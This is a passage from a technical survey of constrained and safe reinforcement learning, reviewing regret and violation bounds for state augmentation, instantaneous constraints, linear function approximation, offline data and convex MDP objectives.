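For a single budget, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an approximation scheme that satisfies the constraint exactly, sacrifices only a little reward, and runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in $1/\varepsilon$. The state records how much reward the policy still has to earn instead of how much cost it has incurred, and the algorithm minimises the cost of earning that reward. The scheme also approximates the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost budget.

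### Separating safety from reward

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, give the agent a damage signal alongside the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) extends the approach to a budget of $k$ units of damage and adds the remaining budget to the state. The value of an action is its ordinary value plus a barrier, which is 0 if the policy is certain to stay within the budget and $-\infty$ otherwise. The barrier has its own Bellman equation that does not involve rewards, so the agent can learn once which actions are unsafe and reuse the result for any reward function.

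*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) learns the barrier with an update similar to Q-learning. If the damage budget is zero, observing damage once is enough to mark an action as permanently unsafe, because it proves that damage has positive probability. Harmless trials can never prove an action safe, but an agent that avoids marked actions suffers damage at most once per state-action pair, except in states where it has already marked every action.

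*Saute RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) applies state augmentation to neural networks. It adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. Any standard algorithm can train the policy on this modified problem. The penalty has to be large. For example, an action that gains 0.6 and breaks the budget once in a thousand runs is unattractive only if the penalty exceeds about 600.

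In Sootla and colleagues' simulated pendulum tasks, three standard algorithms modified in this way stayed within the budget in every test run. They describe these policies as safe with probability 1, but test runs cannot establish that. For example, a hundred safe runs are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

These methods can violate the constraint during training, and McMahan and Zhu leave open how to avoid that. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) solves a one-step version of the problem, in which the limit applies throughout a sequence of $T$ rounds. Its algorithm skips a round if playing might exceed the limit, and underspends slightly so that it seldom has to skip. For a fixed problem with $A$ actions, its regret is of order $A\log T$, the same as when the budget limits only the total.

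### Which guarantees fail

The earlier guarantees apply to time-indexed constraints, which are ordinary expected-cost budgets. They do not extend to per-step and anytime constraints, because an expected-cost budget limits only the average cost.

We can write a per-step constraint as a CMDP by setting each action's cost to its excess over the per-step limit, $\max\{0,c_h(s,a)-\bar c\}$, and setting the budget to zero. No policy can have a negative expected cost, so the Slater margin $\zeta$ is zero and every bound with a factor of $1/\zeta$ becomes infinite. Among the methods in section five's table, only the optimistic linear programs keep their guarantee.

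In return, the penalty on cost no longer has to be exactly right. In the fast/slow example with $\bar c=0.25$, a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of excess cost makes fast worth $1-0.75\lambda$. "Always slow" is the only optimal policy for any $\lambda$ above 0.8, and raising $\lambda$ further does no harm because slow never incurs the penalty.

The coin toss from section six also fails, because the agent may take a forbidden action whenever the coin selects the untested policy. If the only actions are fast and slow, and only slow is known to be safe, a safe agent can never learn the cost of fast.

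A mixture policy meets a per-step or anytime constraint only if every policy in it does, so a bound on net violation does not show that the mixture is safe.

### How a safe set grows

Learning under a per-step constraint with no violations is possible if the agent can infer the cost of an action from the costs of others. Amani and colleagues assume that each action has a known feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of dimension $d_\phi$, and that its cost, its reward and its transition probabilities are linear in this vector. The limit applies to the mean cost, which the agent observes with noise. They make two further assumptions:

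- In every state the agent knows a safe action $a_0(s)$ and its cost, which is below the limit by at least $d$. (If it knows only that the action is safe, it can estimate the margin first, with on the order of $\log K/d^2$ trials.)
- The features available in each state are star-convex around the safe action. This means that for every action, all the blends between it and the safe action are also available.

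Blending two actions serves the same purpose here as the coin toss did for expected costs. If the agent could choose any setting $x$ from 0 (slow) to 1 (fast), its reward would be $0.4+0.6x$ and its cost $\theta x$. Suppose the true $\theta$ is 1, the limit is 0.25, and the agent knows only that $\theta\le2$. It can safely start at $x=0.125$. After 100 trials there, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of its estimate of $\theta$ is 0.08. If the estimate is close to 1, an upper bound two standard errors higher is 1.16, and the safe range extends to about $x=0.22$. With more data, the safe range extends towards $x=0.25$, where the reward is 0.55.

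In several dimensions, the agent fits the cost by least squares and allows an action if its cost is below the limit for every parameter in the confidence set. With high probability, it never takes an unsafe action.

The optimal action may lie outside the current safe set, so the agent must overestimate rewards by enough to compensate. As for OptPess-LP in section six, this raises the exploration bonus by a factor of order $H/d$, and the regret is of order

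$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}}{d}.$$

For randomised policies that limit only the expected cost in each state, Amani and colleagues prove a bound of the same order without star-convexity.

### A correction and a weaker geometry

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original proof for deterministic policies contains an error. The proof needs one error bound that holds for every value function the algorithm might compute. It obtains this bound by approximating those functions with a finite list (a cover), and the bound depends on the logarithm of the list's length. Without constraints, similar action values give similar state values, because the agent maximises over the same actions. Under instantaneous constraints, the set of safe actions also changes with the data, which the original proof did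 not allow for.

Star-convexity repairs the argument, since a small change in the estimated cost then shortens each line of blends only slightly. The corrected theorem gives regret of order

$$H^2\sqrt{d_\phi^3K\log(1/d)}+\frac{H^2d_\phi\sqrt K}{d}$$

when the safe actions cost nothing. The small margin now multiplies a smaller term, because the algorithm has a separate bonus for uncertainty about cost. With $H=10$, $d_\phi=5$, $d=0.1$ and a million episodes, and without constants and logarithms, this is about 6 million, and the original bound is 112 million. The most an agent could lose is 10 million.

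Star-convexity fails if a gap separates the safe actions. For example, a car at a junction can wait or accelerate hard to merge, but anything in between causes a collision. A tiny change in the estimated cost can then remove all the actions beyond the gap, so the best value jumps and the list of value functions can become as long as the number of states.

Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with two local conditions. All features within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the safe action must be available, and the agent must be able to slightly scale back any action whose cost is within $\iota$ of the limit. The agent first plays random actions at distance $\varepsilon$ from the safe action. These actions are all safe, and because the cost is linear, the agent can use them to learn the cost of actions on the far side of a gap. This phase takes on the order of $d_\phi^2/(\varepsilon^2\iota^2)$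 episodes, after which the regret bound is of nearly the same order as before.

Roknilamouki and colleagues acknowledge that the new conditions are not strictly weaker than star-convexity, which does not require a whole neighbourhood of the safe action. Neither version covers a choice between two separate actions such as fast and slow. In their simulated merging task, the algorithm never violated its lane-keeping constraint, but a separately trained module prevented collisions by blocking actions.

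### When states can be unsafe too

If the agent knows a safe action in every state, it can never reach a state where every action is unsafe. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, drop this assumption and limit the cost of each transition. The agent must know a safe subgraph, a set of states and actions that it can follow safely from start to finish. It must also know which next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities. Without this knowledge, they argue, the agent either enters unsafe states or avoids actions that may be optimal.

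Their algorithm builds its safe sets backwards, as in the recursion above, but with pessimistic cost estimates. The agent may know that an action is safe now but be unable to use it because it has not yet verified the steps that follow. The algorithm therefore supplements the usual bonus with bonuses for uncertainty about future and past steps. Besides star-convexity, the analysis assumes that similar safe actions have similar rewards and lead to similar later transitions.

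The regret is of order $H^3\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}/\Delta$. The safety gap $\Delta$ is the limit minus the highest cost in the known subgraph, less an allowance for how much the cost varies with the next state. Shi and colleagues also prove that every safe algorithm has regret of at least

$$\max\Big\{\frac{d_\phi H\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\ \frac{H}{24\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

on some problem, once $K$ is large enough. They conclude that the dependence on $\Delta$ is necessary, but the lower bound shows this only for a term that does not grow with $K$. It does not show that $\sqrt K$ must be divided by $\Delta$. For expected costs, section six gave a lower bound of $\sqrt K/\zeta$, and a similar construction with blended actions might work here.

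### Starting without a safe action

An agent that knows no safe action can still limit its total violation. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, for finitely many states and actions, initially treats every state as safe and every action as harmless. It records each transition and recomputes the sets $\mathcal U_h$ before every episode. Its regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, and its positive violation, summed over the steps the agent actually takes, is of order $\sqrt{SHK}+S^2AH^2$.

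The second term accounts for violations caused by transitions the learner has not seen before. There are at most $S^2AH$ such transitions, and the first occurrence of each can cause violations in at most the $H$ steps of one episode. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least $g$, the first term shrinks to $S/g$ and the total violation stays bounded as $K$ grows.

Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, study the setting with linear features and finitely many actions. Their agent maximises the estimated value minus a weight times an optimistic estimate of the excess cost. In Triple-Q, their earlier algorithm, the weight falls when the agent's cost is under budget. Here it never falls and is at least $k$ after $k$ episodes, which works because the weight applies only to the excess and so cannot be too large. Regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}$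 and positive violation is of order $H\sqrt{d_\phi K}$. They prove lower bounds that grow as $\sqrt K$ for both.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | The agent knows | Action set | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | Safe action in each state | Star-convex | $H^3\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}/d$ (proof needs correction) | 0 |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues | Safe action in each state | Star-convex | $H^2\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}+H^2d_\phi\sqrt K/d$ | 0 |
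| Shi and colleagues | Safe subgraph, possible next states | Star-convex | $H^3\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}/\Delta$ | 0 |
| Xiong and colleagues | That a safe policy exists | Finite | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ | $\sqrt{SHK}+S^2AH^2$ |
| Wei and colleagues | That safe actions exist | Finite | $H^2\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}$ | $H\sqrt{d_\phi K}$ |

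## Function approximation

The tabular bounds of the previous sections grow with the number of states $S$, so they are useless for a robot that works from camera images and rarely sees the same state twice. An agent can still learn if each state-action pair has a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of modest dimension $d_\phi$ and these features determine how the process behaves. Budgets in this section again limit the expected total cost, since section eight covered per-step limits with linear features.

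### Two linear models

A constrained MDP is a linear MDP if transitions, rewards and costs are all linear in known features:

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu_h(s'),\qquad r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h^r,\qquad c_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h^c .$$

The agent doesn't know $\mu_h$, which assigns a vector to each next state. If the features are non-negative and sum to one, we can picture each state-action pair as a mixture of $d_\phi$ hidden situations, each with its own distribution over next states, and the features as the mixture weights. The expected value of the next state, $\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$, is the inner product of $\phi(s,a)$ and a vector that depends only on $V$. The action values of every policy are therefore linear in $\phi$, and the agent has to estimate only $d_\phi$ numbers per step for each value function.

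In a linear mixture MDP, also called a linear kernel MDP, the features include the next state, so that $P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\psi(s,a,s')\cdot\theta_h$ with an unknown vector $\theta_h$. For example, an operator might have ten simulators and know that the true transition model is some weighted average of them. The operator must then learn the weights, whereas an agent in a linear MDP already knows them and must learn the distributions. Tabular problems are a special case of both models, with $d_\phi=SA$ in a linear MDP and $S^2A$ in a linear mixture, but neither model contains the other.

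### Bonuses from feature covariance

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, gave a learning algorithm for constrained linear mixtures (which they call linear MDPs). Each episode has four steps:

1. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\alpha(Q_r-\lambda Q_c)}$, where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the current estimates of its reward and cost values, and rescale.
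2. Play the episode.
3. Update $\lambda$ as in the basic loop of section three, using the estimated cost of the previous policy and the cap $U=2H/\zeta$.
4. Re-estimate the values by least squares, add a bonus to the reward values and subtract one from the cost values.

The bonus replaces the visit counts of the tabular algorithms. Let $\Lambda=I+\sum\phi\phi^\top$, summed over the feature vectors seen so far at a given step. The bonus for a pair with features $\phi$ is

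$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},$$

which is large when $\phi$ points in a direction that the data seldom contain. With one feature per state-action pair it reduces to $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ visits. A new pair gets a small bonus if its features resemble those of pairs the agent has often tried, so the agent can generalise to states it has never seen. Over $K$ episodes, the square roots add up to at most order $\sqrt{d_\phi K}$ per step.

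Ding and colleagues prove that regret and net violation are both of order $d_\phi H^3\sqrt K$, with constants that depend on the Slater margin $\zeta$. In the regret proof, estimation errors contribute $d_\phi H^2\sqrt K$. The remaining factor of $H$ comes from the policy updates, where penalised values can be as large as $2H^2/\zeta$, so this factor is probably $H/\zeta$ rather than $H$. The bound is loose for tabular problems. With 20 states and 5 actions, $d_\phi$ is 2,000, and a version of the algorithm that uses visit counts replaces this factor with $S\sqrt A\approx45$.

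The algorithm runs in polynomial time if it can compute the integral of $\psi(s,a,s')V(s')$ over next states, exactly or by simulation. It must also store the updates from all past episodes, because it multiplies them together to compute the policy in a state the agent has not visited before. Ding and colleagues say that memory use does not grow with the number of episodes because the policy is updated recursively, but that works only when the policy fits in a small table. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022) cite both the storage and the integration among their reasons for proposing a different algorithm in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*.

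### Why a greedy policy breaks the proof

Ghosh and colleagues study linear MDPs, where the agent does not estimate the transition model. At each step it regresses the estimated value of the next state on $\phi(s,a)$, using all past transitions. That estimate depends on the same transitions, so the usual error bound for a fixed function doesn't apply. The proof instead needs a cover of all the value functions that the algorithm might produce. Roknilamouki and colleagues faced a related difficulty under per-step constraints and also needed a cover (section eight). Linear mixtures avoid the problem because the agent regresses each episode's outcome using the value function it held before that episode.

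In an unconstrained MDP, a small cover of the value functions is enough because the value of a state is the maximum of its action values. With a constraint, the agent maximises $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, but it must also estimate the reward and cost values separately because the multiplier update uses the cost value. Neither of these values is a maximum over actions, so the same covering argument does not apply.

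In the fast/slow example, the greedy policy plays fast at $\lambda=0.599$, with reward 1 and cost 1, and slow at $\lambda=0.601$, with reward 0.4 and cost 0. The penalised value changes by only 0.001, while the reward value changes by 0.6 and the cost value by 1. A cover of the action values and multipliers, however fine, is therefore not a cover of the separate state values.

Ghosh and colleagues replace the greedy choice with a softmax policy, which plays action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha(Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a))}$. If the penalised action values change by $\epsilon$, the probabilities change by at most $2\alpha\epsilon$ in total, so a cover that is finer by a factor of about $\alpha$ is enough. The bound depends on the cover's size only through its logarithm, so the finer cover adds only a $\log\alpha$ term. The agent can therefore set $\alpha$ proportional to $K$,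 so that the softmax policy's total loss relative to the greedy policy, at most $KH\log A/\alpha$, does not grow with $K$.

Regret is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}+\frac{H^2\sqrt K}{\zeta},$$

and net violation is of order $H^2\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}$, without the margin. The extra $\sqrt{d_\phi}$ compared with the linear mixture is the price of the cover. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. In each episode it evaluates its policy only in the states it has met so far, and it never computes an integral. For $d_\phi=5$ and $H=10$, the first term falls below the largest possible loss after 12,500 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

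This much smoothing makes the proof work but does not stabilize the policy. In the fast/slow example with a million episodes, the theorem sets $\alpha$ to about 35,000, and the policy goes from playing fast 95% of the time to 5% when $\lambda$ rises by less than 0.0002. A single episode of "always fast" raises $\lambda$ by 0.006. The agent therefore jumps between the two extremes much as in section three, and the bound holds only because net violation lets episodes that satisfy the constraint offset those that violate it. In Ghosh and colleagues' test, a job scheduler with ten states and ten steps, cumulative violation and the multiplier both oscillated over 200,000 episodes.

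A slightly tighter budget reduces net violation to zero for large $K$, but increases the regret by another factor of $H$. For positive violation, *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) changes the multiplier update so that it accumulates only positive estimated violations.

Rates are slower when rewards, costs and transitions drift, as in Ding and Lavaei's setting in section seven. For linear MDPs, *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) proves regret and violation bounds of order $d_\phi^{5/4}H^{9/4}B^{1/4}K^{3/4}$, where $B$ is the total variation. As before, tightening the budget removes the violation once $K$ is large enough. For $d_\phi=5$, $H=10$ and a margin of 1, this requires at least $8\times10^{14}B$ episodes, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

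### Zero violation in every episode

An agent that must satisfy the budget in every episode again needs a baseline policy with a known margin $d$. The linear programs of section six grow with the number of states, and a Lagrange multiplier cannot directly replace them. The value estimates must be clipped to a sensible range at every step, and strong duality can fail because the clipped values are no longer linear in the occupancy measure.

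Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, search for the multiplier directly. For each $\lambda$, their algorithm computes a softmax policy by one backward pass, using optimistic reward values and pessimistic cost values, and checks whether the policy's pessimistic cost is within the budget. There are three cases:

- If the policy for $\lambda=0$ passes, the agent runs it.
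- If even the policy for a very large $\lambda$ fails, the agent runs the baseline.
- Otherwise, it halves the interval between a $\lambda$ that fails and one that passes until the interval is tiny, then runs the policy that passes.

Every policy the algorithm runs is either the baseline or one whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget, so with high probability all of them are safe.

The search over $\lambda$ must be very precise, because changing $\lambda$ by $\epsilon$ can change the estimated cost by up to order $(KH)^H\epsilon$. Testing every point on a grid that fine would take exponential time. According to Kitamura and colleagues, an earlier algorithm for linear MDPs that controls total violation needs computation of order $K^H$. Repeatedly halving the search interval takes a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of $(KH)^H$. With $H=10$ and a million episodes,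 about 230 halvings offset this factor, whereas $K^H=10^{60}$. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time, and its running time does not depend on $S$.

With exact values, a larger $\lambda$ always makes the softmax policy safer, but with estimated values it may not. The proof therefore bounds the estimates between the true values of two slightly different problems. It shows that a large $\lambda$ passes the check whenever the agent's uncertainty about the baseline's cost is small. The agent therefore runs the baseline in at most order $d_\phi^3H^4/d^2$ episodes, up to logarithms. This expression equals 1.25 million for $d_\phi=5$, $H=10$ and $d=1$.

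After that, regret grows as

$$\frac{H^4\sqrt{d_\phi^5K}}{d}.$$

This bound is larger than that of Ghosh and colleagues by a factor of $d_\phi H^2/d$. A factor of $H/d$ comes from the extra reward bonus that compensates for pessimism about costs, as in OptPess-LP. The agent must also estimate how much of this bonus it will collect in later steps, and its uncertainty contributes the remaining factor of $d_\phi H$. With the numbers above, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for about the first three billion episodes.

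Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve zero violation and regret of order $\sqrt K$ without the factor $1/d$. The lower bound in section six partly answers this question. Its one-step problems with three actions are linear CMDPs with $d_\phi=3$, so worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt K/\zeta$ when costs are unknown. An algorithm could still replace $1/d$ with $1/\zeta$, as MA-OPS does for tabular problems.

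### Linear features with a simulator

A simulator removes the need to explore. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, prove for discounted problems that about

$$\frac{d_\phi^2H^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (relaxed)},\qquad\frac{d_\phi^2H^6}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ (strict)}$$

samples are enough, where $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. The algorithm samples only a core set of about $d_\phi$ state-action pairs, chosen so that their features cover all directions well. Since transitions are linear in the features, the expected value of the next state at any other pair is a weighted combination of the expected values at the core pairs.

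The agent draws all its samples at the start and then runs the basic primal-dual loop on them, using one subroutine to solve the penalised MDP and another to estimate the cost of the resulting policy. If both subroutines are accurate to within $f$, the returned mixture loses at most $4f$ in reward and exceeds the budget by at most $6f$. For strict feasibility, the loop uses the smaller budget $b-4f$, and the bound on the reward loss rises to $16fH/\zeta$. As in section four, the factor $H/\zeta$ multiplies the number of samples needed by $H^2/\zeta^2$.

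For relaxed feasibility, the upper bound is a factor of $H$ above the lower bound for unconstrained linear MDPs, $d_\phi^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the strict bound is also tight up to powers of $H$. The same loop with tabular subroutines recovers the bounds of Vaswani and colleagues. Compared with these tabular bounds, linear features save samples once $SA$ exceeds $d_\phi^2H$, which is 2,500 state-action pairs for $d_\phi=5$ and $H=100$.

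The loop takes polynomially many iterations, of order $H^4/(\zeta^2f^2)$, but the theorem assumes a routine that finds the core set. Standard methods find this set by repeatedly searching for the state-action pair whose features the current set covers worst, which may be hard when there are too many states to list.

### Average reward

*Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2023) studies learning in one uninterrupted run with linear features. It gives an algorithm with regret and violation of order $\sqrt{d_\phi^3T}$, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient. An efficient variant achieves order $(d_\phi T)^{3/4}$ for both. A policy-based method by the same researchers achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ with zero violation, but under stronger assumptions.

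In May 2026, Yu and colleagues improved the rate for weakly communicating processes to $T^{2/3}$, using the duality theorem from section two. Their algorithm cuts the run into blocks of $L$ steps and treats each block as an episode. This adds an error of up to a constant $\kappa$ per block, or $\kappa T/L$ in total, because the agent plans as if the process ended with the block. Longer blocks reduce this error, but the multiplier then adjusts less often, which adds an error of order $\sqrt{LT}/\zeta$. With $L=T^{1/3}$, both errors are of order $T^{2/3}$.

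The constant is $\kappa=\kappa_r+2\kappa_c/\zeta$, where $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_c$ are the bias spans of the optimal policy for reward and cost. Earlier work allowed estimated values to vary between states by as much as the block length, which grows with $T$. Yu and colleagues clip them so that they vary by at most $2\kappa$. The regret is of order

$$\Big(\kappa+\frac1\zeta\Big)T^{2/3}+(\kappa+1)\Big(\sqrt{d_\phi^3T}+d_\phi^2T^{1/3}\Big),$$

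so the feature dimension affects only terms that grow more slowly. The bound on net violation is $\zeta$ times the regret bound, plus a term of order $\sqrt T$, and its leading term does not blow up as $\zeta$ shrinks. To halve the average regret, an agent needs 8 times as many steps at the rate $T^{2/3}$ and 16 times as many at $T^{3/4}$.

The algorithm chooses actions greedily but avoids the covering problem. It updates the multiplier with the costs the agent incurred during the block, so it doesn't estimate a separate cost value and needs only the penalised value, which is a maximum over actions. However, the clipping requires the smallest value over all states, so the computation is polynomial in $S$ instead of independent of it.

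The agent must know the margin $\zeta$, the rewards and costs, and the bias spans. Some stationary policy must also be optimal. Yu and colleagues left open whether a $\sqrt T$ rate is attainable. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (section five) has since achieved it for tabular problems with a potential method.

### General policy classes

Neural networks satisfy neither linear model, but natural policy gradient and actor-critic methods work with any differentiable policy. The critic estimates action values from data, and the actor then changes the policy's parameters to favour actions with high penalised value. More data reduce the critic's sampling error, but a second error remains because the parameters may not allow the change implied by the critic's estimates.

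Natural policy gradient approximates the advantage of each action by a linear function of the policy's score vector. Let $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ be the mean squared error of the best such approximation over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. The performance difference lemma of section three averages advantages over the same states and actions, so the approximation error can add as much as $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ per step to the bound at every update, and more data does not reduce this term.

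*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) shows the effect in a learning algorithm for general parametrised policies. Leaving out a term for the mixing time, which is roughly how long the process takes to forget its starting state, the expected regret and violation over $T$ steps are at most of order

$$T\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}+T^{4/5}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \zeta\,T\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}+T^{4/5}.$$

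The factor $\zeta$ comes from dividing by $U-\lambda^*$, as in the basic loop of section three, with $U=2/\zeta$ and $\lambda^*\le1/\zeta$. If $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}=0.0001$, the linear regret term is 1% of the largest possible reward per step, and it exceeds $T^{4/5}$ after about ten billion steps. If $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}=0.01$, this happens after 100,000 steps.

Approximation error also makes zero violation harder to guarantee. In the tabular and linear cases, tightening the budget removes the violation, and the tightening can shrink with more data because the error it must cover also shrinks. With a general class, the budget must stay tighter by about $\zeta\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ per step permanently, which can reduce reward by another $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ per step. The operator also needs an upper bound on $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$, which is hard to get because it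 depends on the states that the unknown optimal policy visits. If the bound is too low, the policy can exceed the budget in every long run, and further training will not correct it. A proof of zero violation that assumes $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}=0$ doesn't carry over to a network that only approximately meets the assumption.

The last-iterate results in section three have the same weakness, since they assume the approximation error is much smaller than the target accuracy. In addition to these limits, parametrised policies have a duality gap even when all gradients are exact (section two).

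### Learning from fixed data

A hospital may have years of treatment records and no permission to experiment. An agent can learn from these records without causing new constraint violations, but it cannot try actions missing from them. Optimism is harmful here because it favours those actions. The agent should instead subtract the covariance bonus from rewards and add it to costs, so that it chooses only policies that look good and safe in the worst case consistent with the data.

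How well this works depends on coverage. Suppose the data consist of $N$ episodes, and that for some number $C$ and every step,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\phi\phi^\top]\preceq C\;\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\phi\phi^\top],$$

meaning that the optimal policy visits no direction of feature space more than $C$ times as often as the data do. The average of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ along the path of $\pi^*$ is then at most about $\sqrt{Cd_\phi/N}$. With confidence widths like those of Ghosh and colleagues, the total uncertainty about $\pi^*$ is of order $H^2\sqrt{Cd_\phi^3/N}$. This is the online rate with $C$ times as many episodes. In the fast/slow example, records of a policy that plays fast 15% of the time give $C\approx1.7$, and records with 1% give $C=25$. If the records contain only slow, no finite $C$ exists, and the agent can justify nothing but "always slow".

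Strict feasibility requires more, because the mixing argument of section six needs a policy that can be proved safe from the data. The policy that generated the data works if it had a safety margin $d$, because the data cover it by construction. The reward loss then grows by a factor of order $H/d$. The operator can't check $C$ directly because $\pi^*$ is unknown, but can check the stronger condition that the data cover every direction of feature space.

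### Tabular, linear and general guarantees

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that grow more slowly. "Known baseline" means a safe policy with a known margin $d$.

| Setting | Class | Samples or regret | Violation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, relaxed | Tabular | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | At most $\varepsilon$ | Polynomial |
| Simulator, relaxed | Linear MDP | $d_\phi^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | At most $\varepsilon$ | Polynomial, given a core set |
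| Simulator, strict | Tabular | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 0 | Polynomial |
| Simulator, strict | Linear MDP | $d_\phi^2H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | 0 | Polynomial, given a core set |
| Episodes | Tabular, two-valued multiplier | $H^4S\sqrt{AK}/\zeta$ | $H^4S\sqrt{AK}$, positive | Polynomial |
| Episodes | Linear mixture | $d_\phi H^3\sqrt K$ ($\zeta$ hidden) | Same, net | Polynomial, given integrals |
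| Episodes | Linear MDP | $H^2\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}+H^2\sqrt K/\zeta$ | $H^2\sqrt{d_\phi^3K}$, net | Polynomial |
| Episodes, known baseline | Tabular, DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | 0 | Polynomial in $S$ |
| Episodes, known baseline | Linear MDP | $H^4\sqrt{d_\phi^5K}/d$ | 0 | Polynomial, independent of $S$ |
| One run | Tabular | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$, net | Polynomial in $S$ |
| One run | Linear MDP | $(\kappa+1/\zeta)T^{2/3}$ | $(\zeta\kappa+1)T^{2/3}$, net | Polynomial in $S$ |
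| One run | General policies | $T\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}+T^{4/5}$ | $\zeta T\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}+T^{4/5}$, in expectation | Policy-gradient steps |

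## Convex constraints and general utilities

In a CMDP, reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so each visit to a state adds the same amount regardless of how often the agent has been there. Some goals are not linear. A robot that maps a building gains little from entering the same room for the hundredth time, and a car that copies a human driver should brake about as often as the driver does, not as much or as little as possible.

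We can express such goals with curved functions. Scale the occupancy measure $\mu$ to sum to one, so that $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. A constrained convex MDP is the problem

$$\max_\mu\ F(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_i(\mu)\le 0,\qquad i=1,\dots,m,$$

where $F$ is concave, each $G_i$ is convex, and $\mu$ satisfies the flow equations of section two. (The name comes from minimising the convex function $-F$. Other papers call the objective a general utility.)

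### Goals that no reward function expresses

Three common goals have this form:

- **Exploration.** The entropy $F(\mu)=-\sum_s\mu(s)\log\mu(s)$, where $\mu(s)=\sum_a\mu(s,a)$, is largest when the agent spends equal time in every state.
- **Imitation.** If a demonstrator has occupancy measure $\mu_E$, the agent can maximise $F(\mu)=-\sum_{s,a}(\mu(s,a)-\mu_E(s,a))^2$.
- **Diversity.** Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, used the constraint $\|\mu-u\|_2\le 0.12$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution over a chosen part of a grid.

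Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that in general no fixed reward $r(s,a)$ has the same optimal policies as such an objective. Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but a curved objective may have only randomised ones. Suppose a demonstrator plays fast 40% of the time in the fast/slow example. A policy that plays fast with probability $p$ scores $F=-2(p-0.4)^2$, so only $p=0.4$ is optimal. No fixed reward makes this the only optimal policy, just as no fixed penalty could in section one.

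Some diversity goals lead to non-convex problems. For example, the skill-discovery method DIAYN trains several policies to visit states that differ as much as possible, which means maximising a convex function. For such objectives, the method of Zahavy and colleagues gives only an upper and a lower bound on the best value.

### Duality with curved functions

The proof of strong duality in section two needs one change. The average of two policies' occupancy measures now has an objective value at least, rather than exactly, the average of theirs, and its constraint values are at most the averages of theirs. The best value is therefore still concave in the budgets, so under Slater's condition an optimal multiplier exists and the duality gap is zero.

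Slater's condition matters more here than in a finite linear problem, where an optimal multiplier always exists. The example in section two with cost $a^2$ and a budget of zero had no optimal multiplier, and a curved constraint can also leave no optimal multiplier when there are finitely many states and actions. Requiring a policy to match a demonstrator exactly violates Slater's condition, and allowing a small distance from the demonstrator restores it.

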